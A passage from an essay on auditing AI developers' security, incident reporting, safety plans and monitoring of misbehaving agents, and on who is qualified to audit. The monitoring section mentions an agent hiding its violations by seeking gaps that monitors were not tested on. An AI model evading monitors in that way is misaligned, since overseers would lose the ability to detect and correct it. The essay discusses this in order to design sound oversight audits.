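| The company protects its unreleased models | Inspect who has access, then try to steal a decoy file | Yes, for a stated period and kind of attacker |
| It reports incidents on time | Trace a sample of internal alerts to see what happened to each | Yes, for incidents that somebody noticed |
| It follows its published safety plan | Compare the plan with the records of each release decision | Yes, however weak the plan |
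| Its monitoring catches misbehaving agents | Plant violations and count how many the monitors miss | Partly, for the kinds of violation planted |
| The model won't behave dangerously | Test it, study it and read records of its use | No |

Security is the most familiar of these subjects, and auditors already examine parts of it for SOC 2 reports. A frontier developer would need a more demanding audit, because a government might spend a great deal to steal its models. A certificate should therefore specify the kind of attacker the developer's defenses were assessed against.

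Incident reporting needs rules about what to report, and those rules are still being developed. The White House task force has put Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, in charge of building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. An auditor could already check whether a company follows its own reporting policy. The most useful evidence would be the alerts that staff closed without telling anyone, since a list of reported incidents doesn't show what the company left out.

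Monitoring is more promising to audit than the model's behavior because the auditor can plant violations and know what the monitors should catch. If the auditor plants 300 violations and the monitors catch them all, they probably miss no more than 1% of violations of that kind, by the same 3/*n* rule. Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones, and an agent trying to hide will look for gaps the auditor didn't test. But the company can fix the failures this test reveals and the auditor can repeat it, which is harder to do with a vague worry about the model's character.

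Some people want audits to cover more than procedures. McNerney's office says California's verifiers independently assess AI systems and models, not just companies' procedures. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the company as a whole, with deep access. The best argument for this broader scope is that a well-organized company with a dangerous model can pass an audit limited to procedures. The FDA similarly found, when it tried to certify developers, that a good appraisal of the company could not replace checks of each product's performance and security.

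That argument is a good reason to make auditors test models, but not to let them certify models as safe. One successful attack proves that a model can do something dangerous, but even a hundred failed attacks don't rule it out. An auditor can instead publish the dangerous abilities and behavior it found, how hard it looked and what it could not examine, much as NIST does for forensic tools.

Desai would be more cautious even about procedures, and thinks credible audits need minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosed methods and independent review of the auditors' work. Technical evaluators understand how models behave, while accountants and security auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, but Desai thinks neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. This seems fair, and it suggests that the value of a certificate issued in the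 next year or two may depend heavily on which firm signed it.

The Transparency Coalition is more optimistic. It compares AI auditors to the accountants who audit companies' finances, and argues that auditors have a reputation to lose, citing Arthur Andersen's collapse after it approved Enron's books. But that risk didn't stop Andersen from approving them. Investors could also eventually see that Enron's money was missing, whereas an AI auditor that wrongly approves a safety plan may look competent for years if nothing goes wrong.
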